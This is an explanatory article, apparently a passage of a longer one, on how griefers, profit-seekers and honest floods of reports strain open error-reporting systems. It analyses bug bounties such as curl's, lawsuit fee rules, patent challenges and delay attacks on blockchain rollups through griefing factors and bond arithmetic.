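# Griefing, frivolous challenges and denial of service in open error-reporting systems

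## What is an open error-reporting system, and how can reports harm it?

An open error-reporting system lets anyone submit a report that some claim, product or action is wrong, and commits someone to deciding whether the report is right. Software companies run such systems to find security flaws, social media platforms run them to find abusive posts, and some blockchains rely on them to catch fraud. Courts and patent offices are older examples. Writing a report often takes far less effort than checking one, so in any of these systems, a person who files many bad reports can use up the time and money of the people who check them. A crowd of people filing good reports can do the same.

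### The common structure

Every such system has a claim that may be wrong and a reporter who disputes it. It has an adjudicator, meaning whoever or whatever decides if the reporter is right: a software maintainer, a court, a vote, a computer program. It has a default outcome, which is the state of affairs that holds while the matter is pending. And it usually attaches a reward or a penalty to the decision. The parts look like this in practice:

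- In a rollup, a service that processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts the results back to it, a watcher who thinks a result is false locks up a deposit and disputes it, a program on the main chain settles who is right, the result stays unconfirmed until then, and the loser forfeits the deposit.
- In a bug bounty, a company invites strangers to report security flaws, its engineers judge each report while the software stays in use, and the company pays for the flaws that they confirm.
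- In a court, a plaintiff alleges that a defendant did wrong, a judge or jury decides, the defendant usually owes nothing until judgment, and the loser may have to pay damages or costs.
- At a patent office, a challenger pays a fee and argues that the office should never have granted a certain patent, officials rule on the argument, the patent stays in force meanwhile, and the owner loses whatever parts of it fail.
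- With a flag button, a user reports someone else's post, a moderator or a program decides if it breaks the rules, the post stays up or disappears in the meantime depending on the platform, and the author may lose the account while the person who pressed the button usually risks nothing.

A challenge is a report that opens a formal dispute, as in the rollup or the patent office. A bond is a deposit that a party forfeits if it loses. A system is permissionless if anyone can use it without prior approval or proof of identity.

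### Why let anyone report?

One honest outsider can catch an error that every insider has missed or that an insider wants to hide. A rollup operator who posts a false balance has no reason to correct it, and the owner of a weak patent has no reason to say so. A fixed panel of approved checkers could look for such errors, but somebody has to choose the panel, and an attacker then knows whom to bribe or wear down.

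The software project curl illustrates what outsiders can add. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of people use it, mostly without knowing, because other programs contain it. Few projects have had as much scrutiny, yet engineers at the security company Aisle, working with AI tools, found flaws that led to 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, as curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg reported in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). A week earlier, Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the project would bring a release forward by a few weeks because one report had exposed a serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that curl rated as high severity. Aisle was a known team that cooperated closely with the maintainers, so its record is better evidence for the value of outside reviewers in general than for the value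 of anonymous strangers.

Some maintainers now doubt that outsiders add much. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers can run the same language models as outside researchers and get the same results. On this view, insight is no longer scarce, and the bottleneck is working out which suspected flaws are real, which an unknown outsider can hardly help with. The argument is persuasive where insiders want to find their own errors, but much less so where they profit from them, which is the situation that rollups, courts and patent challenges exist to address.

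### Malice, profit and honest excess

Too many reports can arrive for three quite different reasons.

Griefing, a term from video games, means accepting a loss in order to impose losses on others, with no gain inside the system. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, a study from the blockchain arbitration company Kleros, gives the example of public lists to which anyone can propose an entry. An attacker puts up a deposit to challenge an entry that plainly belongs on the list. The attacker loses the deposit when the vote favors the entry, but the entry still has to wait for the vote.

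Other people want money and do not much care if their reports are right. If reports are free to send, someone who sends a hundred worthless ones to a bug bounty profits when a tired engineer pays for one of them. This person does not want to hurt the company and would stop if the payments stopped.

Reports can also overload a project when nobody is at fault. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented, AI-generated reports had practically disappeared from curl's inbox since the spring, but that accurate ones had replaced them in numbers the team found harder to deal with. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore these reports, because real flaws leave users exposed no matter how they were found. The project also cannot keep minor vulnerabilities out of CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, by declining to register them. Stenberg (2026) explains in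 *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that CVE has an appeals process, so someone else will list a true vulnerability if curl refuses.

A remedy for one of these problems can be useless or harmful against another. Abolishing rewards removes the profit-seeker's motive but not the griefer's. curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. In *Daniel's week* of February 12, Stenberg (2026) noted that fewer reports were coming in but thought it too early to draw conclusions, partly because the project had changed its reporting platform at the same time. Charging for failed reports hurts profit-seekers badly but only limits griefers, who have already accepted a loss. It may also deter honest reporters who are fairly sure they are right but cannot afford the charge if they are wrong.

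A project that receives more honest reports than it can check needs more checking capacity, or reporters who do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to six open-source projects. This shifts the work to two companies that have the resources to do it. curl, which lacks such resources, began handling less serious reports in public in late October 2026 in the hope that volunteers would share the work. Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work, and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

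Choosing among these remedies is hard because an adjudicator can see the report but not the motive behind it. A griefer's false report can be identical to one from a beginner who misread the code.

### One attacker, many names

One defence is to limit each person to, say, two open reports at a time, or to ban anyone who files five bad ones. Such limits work only if the system can tell people apart. In a Sybil attack, one party acts under many identities. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, newcomers can show that they are separate parties only by performing a task that one party could not perform alone, such as solving two computational puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can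 reuse the same resources for each test and create as many identities as it likes. Douceur concluded that the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources and simultaneous testing of everyone, are unrealistic in any large system.

A permissionless error-reporting system therefore cannot rely on bans, quotas or reputations that start at zero. A charge on every report works better, because a hundred reports cost the same whether they are filed under one name or a hundred.

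### The griefing factor

The standard measure of how cheaply one party can hurt others comes from work on proof of stake, a way of running a blockchain in which participants, called validators, lock up deposits and earn rewards for signing blocks of transactions. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, defined it as follows. A mechanism has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can sacrifice $1 to cause $N of losses to the other participants:

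griefing factor = victims' loss ÷ attacker's loss

In the simplest example from the Kleros study, Alice can give up $1 of earnings to stop Bob from earning $2, which gives a griefing factor of 2. The factor is infinite if the attack costs the attacker nothing or makes a profit.

The same calculation works in hours. Suppose that a worthless report takes 5 minutes to write and 3 hours to refute. Each minute of the attacker's time then uses up 36 minutes of the checkers' time (180 ÷ 5). According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report to curl occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work, so the ratio for a report that took 5 minutes to write would be between 18 and 144.

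Automation raises the ratio of handling cost to reporting cost by making reports cheaper to produce. In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an estimate by the firm Contrast Security for an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at an assumed 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. The example does not involve griefing, but an attacker could buy the same scan.

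*The Triangle of Harm* (Buterin, 2019) aims to keep the factor low by designing the rules of a proof-of-stake system to cap the ratio of harm to cost for every category of attack. The Kleros study shows the limit of this approach with the example of a validator's signature that fails to appear on time. The protocol cannot distinguish a validator who stayed silent from a producer of the next block who left the signature out, so it penalizes both. If the validator loses $2 and the block producer loses $1, a malicious producer can destroy $2 for $1, a factor of 2, while a malicious validator has a factor of only ½. Swapping the penalties swaps the factors. The two factors are always reciprocals, so one of them must be at least 1.

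When a maintainer can't reproduce a crash that a stranger reported, the stranger may have made it up, or the maintainer may have tested carelessly. A rule that fines the stranger whenever this happens protects maintainers from liars, but it also lets a hostile maintainer punish honest reporters.

Even when the griefing factor is low, someone may still attack because they gain something outside the system. *Casper*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, proposes a companion measure called the "ulterior factor", which is the attacker's gains outside the system divided by their losses inside it. A trader who loses a $1,000 bond to delay a rival's payment, and makes $5,000 from the delay, has an ulterior factor of 5. This is griefing in the strict sense because the gain lies outside the system, even though the trader's motive is profit.

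### The arithmetic of a queue

Every report joins a queue, whatever the motive behind it. If a team can check 10 reports a week and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 every week. After a year it reaches 104, and a report that arrives then will wait more than ten weeks to be checked. Raising capacity to 12 a week stops the growth but leaves the backlog at 104.

Queues also form below full capacity, because reports come in bunches and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and random checking times, the average number of reports waiting or under review is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the arrival rate divided by capacity. For a team that can check 10 reports a week, that average is 1 if it receives 5 a week, 9 if it receives 9, and 99 if it receives 9.9. If the team already receives 9 honest reports a week, an attacker can do serious damage by adding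 less than one more per week.

The confirmed rate, the share of reports that the adjudicator finds to be right, determines how much reviewing the team does for each real fault it finds. At a rate of 5%, the team reviews 20 reports, on average, to find one real fault. If each review takes 3 hours, that is 60 hours of checking before anyone starts on a repair. A team that can review 10 reports a week confirms about one real fault every two weeks.

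The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities can understate how many were useful, though. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, at the project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as confirmed (11.1%), or one for every nine reports reviewed. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that deserved fixing. Only four identified no real problem, though following the advice in one of them would have introduced the vulnerability it described. curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports are no different. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

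Reports can increase faster than a team can hire people to assess them. In September 2025, a team of seven assessed the three or four security reports that curl received each week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Thirteen months later, curl received about ten a day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24).

### Who gets hurt, and when

The most visible harm is delay. If a claim is suspended by default until someone rules on it, even a challenge that is certain to fail holds it up, and an attacker can prolong the process by taking the maximum time allowed at every step. Honest reporters face delays too, since their reports sit in the same queue. When curl's maintainers needed a rest, they closed the intake from July 1 to August 3, 2026, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), and anyone who found a flaw in those weeks had to wait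 to report it.

Exhausting the checkers takes longer and is harder to reverse. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Buterin's paper shows how an attacker could drive checkers out deliberately. In the model, a fixed reward is split among all validators, and an attacker who controls just over half of them ignores everyone else's messages. The others earn nothing and leave. The attacker's income roughly doubles, and nobody remains to resist an attack on the chain itself. Buterin calls this a discouragement attack. The same two steps could work against any volunteer body of checkers. The attacker would first bury them in worthless reports until they quit, then commit the fraud they would have caught.

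The remaining harm is to the target of a report, and it occurs when a system acts on reports before anyone checks them, as when a platform hides a post once enough users have flagged it. If opponents flag a candidate's post on the eve of an election and a moderator correctly restores it a week later, the flaggers have still succeeded in hiding it during the vote. Leaving every post up until review would prevent this, but real threats and stolen photographs would also stay public until then.

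## When does a worthless challenge pay, and can a deposit stop it?

A bond has to be large enough to make worthless challenges unprofitable without deterring honest reporters, and sometimes no amount does both.

### The filing condition

Someone who files a worthless challenge can profit in two ways. The adjudicator may uphold it by mistake, or it may bring in money whatever the ruling, for instance because the target pays to be rid of it. Five quantities matter:

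- e, the chance that the adjudicator wrongly upholds the challenge
- R, the reward for a successful challenge
- s, the side gain from delay or from a settlement
- c, the cost of filing
- B, the bond, which the filer forfeits on losing

On average the filer collects eR + s, pays c, and loses the bond with probability 1 − e. Filing therefore pays when

eR + s − c − (1 − e)B > 0

and a bond deters it only if

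B > (eR + s − c) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose the adjudicator wrongly upholds one worthless challenge in 20, the reward is $1,000, filing costs $5 and the challenger gains nothing else. Without a bond, a worthless challenge earns $50 − $5 = $45 on average. The challenger loses the bond in 95% of cases, so the bond must exceed $45 ÷ 0.95, or about $47, to make such challenges unprofitable.

Honest reporters face the same bond, and adjudicators sometimes reject good reports. Let q be an honest reporter's chance of winning and k the cost of investigating and filing. This person takes part only if

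B ≤ (qR − k) ÷ (1 − q)

If a reporter has a 70% chance of winning and does $400 of work, the deposit limit is $300 ÷ 0.3, or $1,000. At that deposit, the reporter breaks even on average, with a 70% chance of gaining $600 and a 30% chance of losing $1,400.

Any bond between about $47 and $1,000 deters worthless challenges without deterring honest ones. This range is the bond window. A flat fee has a narrower window, from $45 to $300, because honest reporters pay it even when they are right.

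Side gains quickly eliminate the range of bonds that would deter worthless challenges without deterring honest reports. For the trader who makes $5,000 by delaying a rival's payment, s is $5,000. With everything else unchanged, the bond must exceed about $5,311 to deter the trader, which is more than five times what the honest reporter will accept.

| Bond | Largest side gain it deters | Chance of winning that an honest reporter needs |
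|---|---|---|
| $47 | $0 | 43% |
| $500 | $430 | 60% |
| $1,000 | $905 | 70% |
| $5,311 | $5,000 | 90% |

More accurate rulings barely help against the trader. Even if the adjudicator never upheld a worthless challenge, the bond would have to exceed $4,995, because the trader profits from the wait rather than the ruling. Faster decisions would help, as would letting the payment go ahead while the challenge is pending.

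### Griefers and other outside motives

A griefer's satisfaction also counts as s, and system designers cannot observe it. Rasmusen (1996), in *Nuisance Suits*, surveys reasons for suing that do not depend on a settlement, including grudges, publicity and delay. For example, someone in a land-use dispute may sue to gain time to lobby for a change in the law.

A bond works against such people mainly by making harm more expensive for them. Suppose that each worthless report costs the checkers $500 on average, counting their time and any mistaken rewards. With the $47 bond that stops profit-seekers, the griefer loses almost nothing on average, so the griefing factor is practically unlimited. With a $100 bond, the griefer loses $50 per report, for a factor of 10. A $500 bond lowers the factor to about 1.2. If the checkers receive the forfeited $500 bonds, they recover nearly all of their loss,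 but a rich enough griefer can still keep filing reports.

### Who stays away

The formula for honest reporters assumes they can afford the bond. A student with $200 in savings cannot post a $500 bond, however good the report. Even a reporter certain to win needs the cash up front and has to do without it until the ruling. The operators of the rollup Arbitrum set bonds that few individuals could post alone.

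Inexperience has a similar effect. A beginner who rates the chance of winning at 50% will accept a bond of at most $200 in the example above, and one who rates it at 40% will not accept any bond. Reporters decide using their own estimates, so a bond selects for confidence as well as accuracy. It may deter a cautious person who is right, while an overconfident person who is wrong will still post it.

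Volunteers are the hardest case for a bond. With no reward, the formula gives a negative number, so an honest reporter already works at a loss and takes part out of goodwill. A bond would make them risk money as well as donate their time. curl, which no longer pays for reports, has declined to charge for them.

### Why would anyone settle a hopeless case?

Economists who study law have worked on the side gain s for decades, mostly to explain why defendants pay to settle lawsuits that have almost no chance in court. A plaintiff who would lose money by going to trial has no obvious threat to make, so a defendant who knows this could refuse to pay.

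In *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, Rosenberg and Shavell (1985) show that a worthless claim can pay because of the order in which the two sides spend money. In their example, a plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim for $1,000 that has a 1% chance of success. The plaintiff would never take it to trial, which would cost another $100 for an expected award of $10. But a defendant who does not respond loses the full $1,000 by default, and responding costs $200. If the plaintiff demands $180 to settle, the defendant's cheapest option is to pay, even though both sides know that the plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant responded. After the filing cost, the plaintiff makes $155.

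A worthless suit generally pays when filing it costs less than both the sum at stake and the cost of a defence, regardless of the chance of winning. Owners of weak patents can extract settlements for the same reason.

The same mechanism helps some honest people. Rosenberg and Shavell consider a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 whose trial would cost $250. The expected award is only $210, so this plaintiff would not go to trial either, but can still settle for up to $200. A rule that eliminated every suit not worth taking to trial would eliminate this one too.

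A defendant who faces many similar suits has some protection. If 1,000 suits raise the same issue, and the common defence costs $20,000 plus $50 per case, each case costs an average of $70 to defend, which caps what each plaintiff can extract. The defendant may also fight one case at a loss to discourage others.

The model assumes that the challenger wins by default if the other side does not respond. It fits a rollup in which an operator who does not answer a challenge in time loses, but not a bug bounty, where a company loses nothing by ignoring a report unless the flaw is real. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, objected that the model is limited even in court, because in many lawsuits the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too.

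### When the defendant cannot tell

Bebchuk's explanation is that plaintiffs know things, such as how badly they were hurt, that defendants do not. The defendant makes one offer without knowing whether the plaintiff would go to trial. A higher offer avoids some trials but also pays more to plaintiffs who were bluffing.

The model gives a formula for the best offer, and a numerical example shows who pays for the bluffing. Suppose a trial costs the two sides $300 in total, and genuine claimants, meaning those willing to go to trial, would each gain between $0 and $1,000 from a trial after costs, with the amounts spread evenly over that range.

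| Share of suits that are bluffs | Defendant's best offer | Genuine claimants who refuse it and go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 | 70% |
| 10% | $189 | 81% |
| 20% | $50 | 95% |
| 25% | $0 | 100% |

Bluffing becomes less profitable as more people do it, because each additional bluffer lowers the settlement defendants offer. But it also hurts genuine claimants, who get lower offers or have to litigate. In *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, Bone considers this effect on legitimate settlements more serious than the cost of litigating frivolous suits. Measures that help defendants tell genuine claims from bluffs, such as requiring evidence early, benefit both defendants and genuine claimants.

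In the model, only the defendant makes offers, so a plaintiff cannot reveal anything by the size of a demand. Filing is also free, so the model cannot show what a filing fee would do.

Bone cites a 1990 model by the economist Avery Katz that predicts that higher filing costs will not deter frivolous suits. An invented example shows how this can happen. A defendant receives many demands for $180 and cannot tell which are genuine. If refused, genuine claimants go to court, which costs the defendant $400 each, and bluffers give up. When 40% of claimants are bluffers, refusing everyone costs an average of $240 per demand, so the defendant pays everyone $180 instead. More bluffers arrive as they hear about the payments. Once they make up 55% of claimants, refusing costs the same as paying, and the defendant starts to pay only some of the demands.

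Bluffers keep filing as long as the chance of payment times $180 covers the filing cost. If filing costs $25, they break even when the defendant pays 14% of demands. If a court doubles the cost to $50, they break even at 28%. Some bluffers then stay away, so a smaller share of demands are bluffs and the defendant pays more often. Once the defendant pays 28% of demands, bluffers return, and their share goes back to 55%. Only a fee of $180 or more would keep them all out.

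A bond works better in this example, but only if the defendant receives it. A $200 bond that goes to the defendant whenever a plaintiff gives up makes refusal more attractive, and the share of bluffers falls from 55% to about 37%. If the court keeps the money, the share doesn't change.

### Spreading the cost over stages

A plaintiff whose suit is not worth its total cost may still find it worth finishing once part of that cost has been spent. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, argued that many more threats to sue are therefore credible, because lawsuit costs are spread over time. Rasmusen explains the reasoning by working backwards. Just before the last stage, the plaintiff has little left to spend, so the threat to finish is credible and the defendant settles. Expecting that settlement, the plaintiff is willing to pay for the stage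 before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage.

The 1%-chance lawsuit shows how strong the effect could be. If the plaintiff's $100 and the defendant's $200 in costs are split into 20 equal stages, each stage costs them $5 and $10. Before the last stage, the plaintiff can spend $5 to pursue an expected $10. Settling then would save both sides that stage's costs, and if they split the savings equally, they settle for $12.50. The settlement is $2.50 higher at each earlier stage, so at the outset it is $60, for a claim with an expected award of $10. If the plaintiff had faced a single bill of $100, the threat to sue would not have been credible. A companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk, 1996), showed that dividing costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

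The result depends heavily on the equal split. If the defendant can settle for the least the plaintiff would accept, the claim is worth $5 before the last stage and nothing one stage earlier, so the threat to sue is no longer credible. *Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007) rejects Bebchuk's conclusion and argues that sunk costs make weak defences credible but not weak suits. The theory also requires the plaintiff to have some chance of winning. If a computer program decides the dispute and always reaches the right answer, the last stage is never worth paying for, and a multi-round dispute yields nothing unless delay itself is valuable.

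### Penalties when adjudicators make mistakes

An honest reporter with a 70% chance of winning forfeits the bond 30% of the time. One response is to adjust the reward along with the penalty. *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) analyses the two together. A bigger reward attracts honest reporters far more than people with worthless challenges, because honest reporters win far more often. In the example with the $5,000 side gain, tripling the reward to $3,000 again makes it possible to set a bond that deters worthless challenges but that the honest reporter will accept. Deterrence then takes a bond of about $5,416, and the honest reporter will accept up to $5,667. But the rewards need funding, and the reporter still has to find $5,416. Large rewards also tempt insiders to plant errors for a friend to report.

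Another response is to take the bond only from challengers who lose and whose challenge is ruled frivolous. If the adjudicator rules that 80% of failed worthless challenges are frivolous, but only 10% of failed honest ones, the bond needed to deter a challenger who stands to gain the $5,000 rises to about $6,638. The honest reporter, who now forfeits the bond only 3% of the time, will accept one of up to $10,000. This works only if the adjudicator can tell frivolous challenges from honest ones and is willing to rule that a challenge is frivolous.

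Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets American judges sanction filings that lack a reasonable basis, but they have often been unwilling to do so. Rasmusen describes a case in which an appeals court ordered a trial judge to impose sanctions and the judge cut them from $58,550 to $1,000. A 1993 amendment made the sanctions optional.

A third approach, which Rosenberg and Shavell proposed later, would let a defendant declare in advance that any settlement will be unenforceable, leaving a nuisance plaintiff with nothing to collect. The title of Ted Sichelman's reply, *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, gives the main objection. The plaintiff with a good $300 claim and a $250 trial bill also depends on a settlement.

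### What happened when losers had to pay

In most Western countries the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's legal costs. Economists call this the English rule, while under the American rule each side pays its own. The English rule works like a bond equal to the other side's costs, except that nobody deposits the money in advance, so it has little effect on plaintiffs who could not pay.

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the rule eliminates nuisance suits. The defendant can safely spend $200 on a defence, because the plaintiff will withdraw and owe the $200. The honest plaintiff with the $300 claim gains, because a trial now offers an expected award of $210 against expected costs of $135. That makes the threat to sue credible, so the defendant will settle for up to the full $300. The rule makes people more willing to go to trial if their chance of winning is higher than the defendant's share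 of the two sides' total costs, and less willing if it is lower. Rosenberg and Shavell did not recommend the rule on this basis, since it could also increase total litigation.

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs won more often at trial under the rule, and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the quality of the claims must have improved. Their main data set held about 8,050 claims that insurers had reported to the state, two-thirds of them under the English rule. The average award to a winning plaintiff was $321,346 under the English rule and $215,828 under the American rule, in 1980 dollars.

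The two groups of trials are hard to compare because the English rule also affects which cases settle. If it sends more strong cases to trial, awards will rise even if the claims as a whole are no better. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that rests on strong assumptions. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, instead calculated upper and lower bounds. They estimated that about 20% of the English-rule trials would have settled under the American rule. They then removed the top 20% of awards, and separately the bottom 20%, to see which results held both times. They also left out cases near the two dates when the law changed.

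| Outcome | Hughes and Snyder: English rule | American rule | Helland and Yoon: English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Remaining claims settled | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Trials won by plaintiffs | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The studies disagree about whether plaintiffs dropped more claims under the English rule. Helland and Yoon found that they dropped fewer of the claims filed in court. The result held when unfiled claims were included, with 49.6% dropped under the rule and 57.7% without it. Helland and Yoon also confirmed that the median award rose, from about $225,000 to between $335,000 and $685,000 in 2011 dollars. The average settlement rose too, but the result for the average award was inconclusive. Hughes and Snyder had earlier found that defendants spent $13,214 more on cases that went to trial, but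 Helland and Yoon could not confirm any increase in defence costs.

There is better evidence that the claims that remained were worth more, but this doesn't show that the rule removed frivolous claims. Average payments would also have risen if the rule had frightened off honest patients with small injuries. Florida's doctors had pushed for the rule, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed, after one of them had to pay a plaintiff's lawyers a multi-million-dollar fee. Filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before the repeal took effect, which suggests that some plaintiffs wanted to keep the rule.

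A 2010 reform in England and Wales allows a test of the opposite change, a lower penalty for losing. One of the two courts that hear intellectual property cases there capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) compares that court with the other, which had no cap, using more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013. Patent case filings increased after the cap. Smaller plaintiffs won less often and settled more often, as one would expect if the lower penalty encouraged weaker cases. The cap probably also allowed people with reasonable claims to sue when they could not have risked an unlimited bill.

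Judges with discretion over costs do not always make the loser pay. *When Courts Determine Fees in a System With a Loser Pays Norm* studied Israel, where judges have full discretion, and found that in most tort cases only one side has to pay the other's costs if it loses.

### Should reporters pay?

The basic argument for charging people to file a claim is that they ignore the costs they impose on others. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, showed that this tends to produce too many lawsuits. A charge also works against someone who files under a thousand identities, and the money can pay for checking claims.

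A deposit also gives reporters a reason to check their own work. Many bad filings come from people who never investigated, and Bone shows that filing without investigating can be rational even for plaintiffs who know that a frivolous suit will earn them nothing. Suppose a software scanner lists suspected flaws, each with a 10% chance of being real. The reward for a real flaw is $1,000, filing costs $5, and checking costs $50. Filing everything unchecked earns an average of $95 per item, while checking first earns only $49.50, so the reporter files everything. If reporters lose a deposit of $51 or more on each false report, checking first becomes the better choice.

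Reporters also ignore the benefits to others. A person who reports a flaw in widely used software protects millions of users and receives nothing from them, so there may be too few honest reports even without a charge. If the organization that judges reports also keeps the forfeited bonds, it earns money by rejecting good reports. Giving the bonds to someone else removes that incentive, but then the money no longer compensates the checkers.

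Bonds make the most sense where rulings are reliable, side gains are small and honest reporters can expect a substantial reward. They make the least sense for unpaid volunteers who report to a company that judges its own mistakes.

### When filing costs almost nothing

The studies of Florida and England predate language models that can draft a plausible complaint in seconds. These models lower c in the filing condition, but where a bond already exists, that has little effect on the bond needed. If c falls from $5 to zero, the bond needed in the first example rises only from about $47 to $53.

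Without a bond, the only barrier to filing a worthless report is the cost of writing it. Many free systems never needed a bond because writing a convincing report took work. If the reward is $1,000 and the filer gains nothing else, a worthless report that costs $50 to write pays only if the adjudicator wrongly accepts more than one in 20 such reports. At $5 the break-even rate is one in 200, and at 5 cents it is one in 20,000, which is lower than any human reviewer's error rate.

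AI can also make honest investigation cheaper. If its cost, k, falls from $400 to $50, the honest reporter in the first example will accept a bond of up to about $2,167 instead of $1,000. AI can reduce nuisance settlements too, by making claims cheaper to answer. If a defence costs $5 instead of $200, each plaintiff can extract at most $5, though thousands may file claims.

An increase in e would be more dangerous. If AI makes worthless reports so convincing that adjudicators accept half of them, the bond needed to deter them rises to $1,000 even with no side gain, and that is the most the original honest reporter would accept. More convincing worthless reports could therefore close the window even if their number did not increase.

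Where defendants cannot tell bluffs from genuine claims, free filing mostly hurts honest people. In the example with the $180 demands, if filing costs $25, bluffers break even when the defendant pays 14% of demands. If filing costs $1, they break even when the defendant pays fewer than 1%. Bluffers are no worse off with the lower fee, since they break even either way. But the defendant now refuses nearly everyone, so genuine claimants, who once had some chance of a quick settlement, almost always have to go to court.

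## How can an attacker stall a blockchain dispute it is bound to lose?

In a rollup, a computer program decides each dispute, and an honest party who answers every move in time always wins. An attacker therefore gains nothing from the ruling. But waiting for the ruling can hurt everyone who uses the rollup, and an honest party who runs out of money can no longer answer.

### How a rollup settles a dispute

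Thousands of computers repeat every transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, which makes computing there slow and expensive. Rollups therefore do the computing elsewhere and post only the compressed transactions and a short claim about the result. An optimistic rollup treats the claim as correct unless someone disputes it within about a week. The two largest are Base and Arbitrum One. Anyone moving money from Arbitrum One back to Ethereum must wait until a claim covering the withdrawal becomes final. This takes 6.4 days if nobody disputes the claim, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation.

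Rerunning an hour of rollup transactions on Ethereum to see who is right would cost too much, so the two sides first narrow down their disagreement through a procedure called the bisection game. Suppose they dispute a computation with 1,024 steps. Both accept the starting point. The party that made the claim states where the computation stood after step 512. If the challenger disputes that midpoint, the error must be in the first half, and otherwise it must be in the second. They split that half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which a program on Ethereum can run. A computation of a billion steps takes only 30 rounds.

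To prevent stalling, each side has a chess clock that runs during its turn, and a side whose clock runs out loses. In Arbitrum's original system each clock held one challenge period, about a week. An honest party needs only a few hours to make its moves, and the rest of the time is a precaution against censorship. An attacker could bribe the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves, and designers think this could go on for roughly a week before Ethereum's users stepped in. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this contest. At each of the defender's turns, the attacker either pays the bribe or lets the move through and saves the money for later, while the defender decides how much to offer for inclusion. Longer clocks make censorship more expensive, but they also let an attacker stall for longer.

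### Losing slowly on purpose

Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, described its first protocol in 2018. Felten explains in *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* that an attacker willing to forfeit one bond after another could have stopped the protocol indefinitely by posting false claims, because refuting each claim sent the rollup back to its last confirmed state.

The version that went live in 2020 let rival claims coexist until disputes had eliminated all but one. Each supporter of a claim posted a bond on it, could take part in only one dispute at a time, and was eliminated after one loss.

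To attack this version, one person posts a bond on a false claim, and N − 1 accomplices post bonds on the true one. The first attacker then disputes each accomplice in turn before any honest party can, which is possible if the attacker can get transactions into Ethereum's blocks first. The accomplices deliberately lose, even though their claim is true, by giving wrong midpoints or letting their clocks run out. Both players want to waste time, so each can use up a full clock, and a single dispute can last two challenge periods. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, put the total delay at about 2N challenge periods. With one-week periods, ten bonds would delay the result by around 20 weeks. Felten had earlier estimated N periods, but noted that each accomplice might take up to two.

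Honest parties could not prevent this by vouching for the true claim's supporters, because an accomplice looks exactly like an honest supporter until it starts to lose. For the same reason, each honest party had to post its own bond rather than rely on another to defend the true claim.

The attack cannot make a false claim final, but it delays every withdrawal from the rollup. Offchain Labs therefore let only a little over ten approved, well-known organizations post and dispute claims.

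Running every dispute at the same time would remove the delay but allow a more dangerous resource-exhaustion attack. If 10 honest parties face 100 attackers, they have 1,000 disputes to fight. They will eventually get their bonds back, but they have to pay transaction fees in the meantime, and each attacker's forfeited bond may have to be split among ten winners, which might not cover those fees. A separate bond for each dispute would cover them, but honest parties would then need even more cash at the start. If they run out, they miss their deadlines and the false claim wins. This can end in the theft of the money on the rollup, whereas a delay attack only makes people wait for it.

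### Claims compete instead of people

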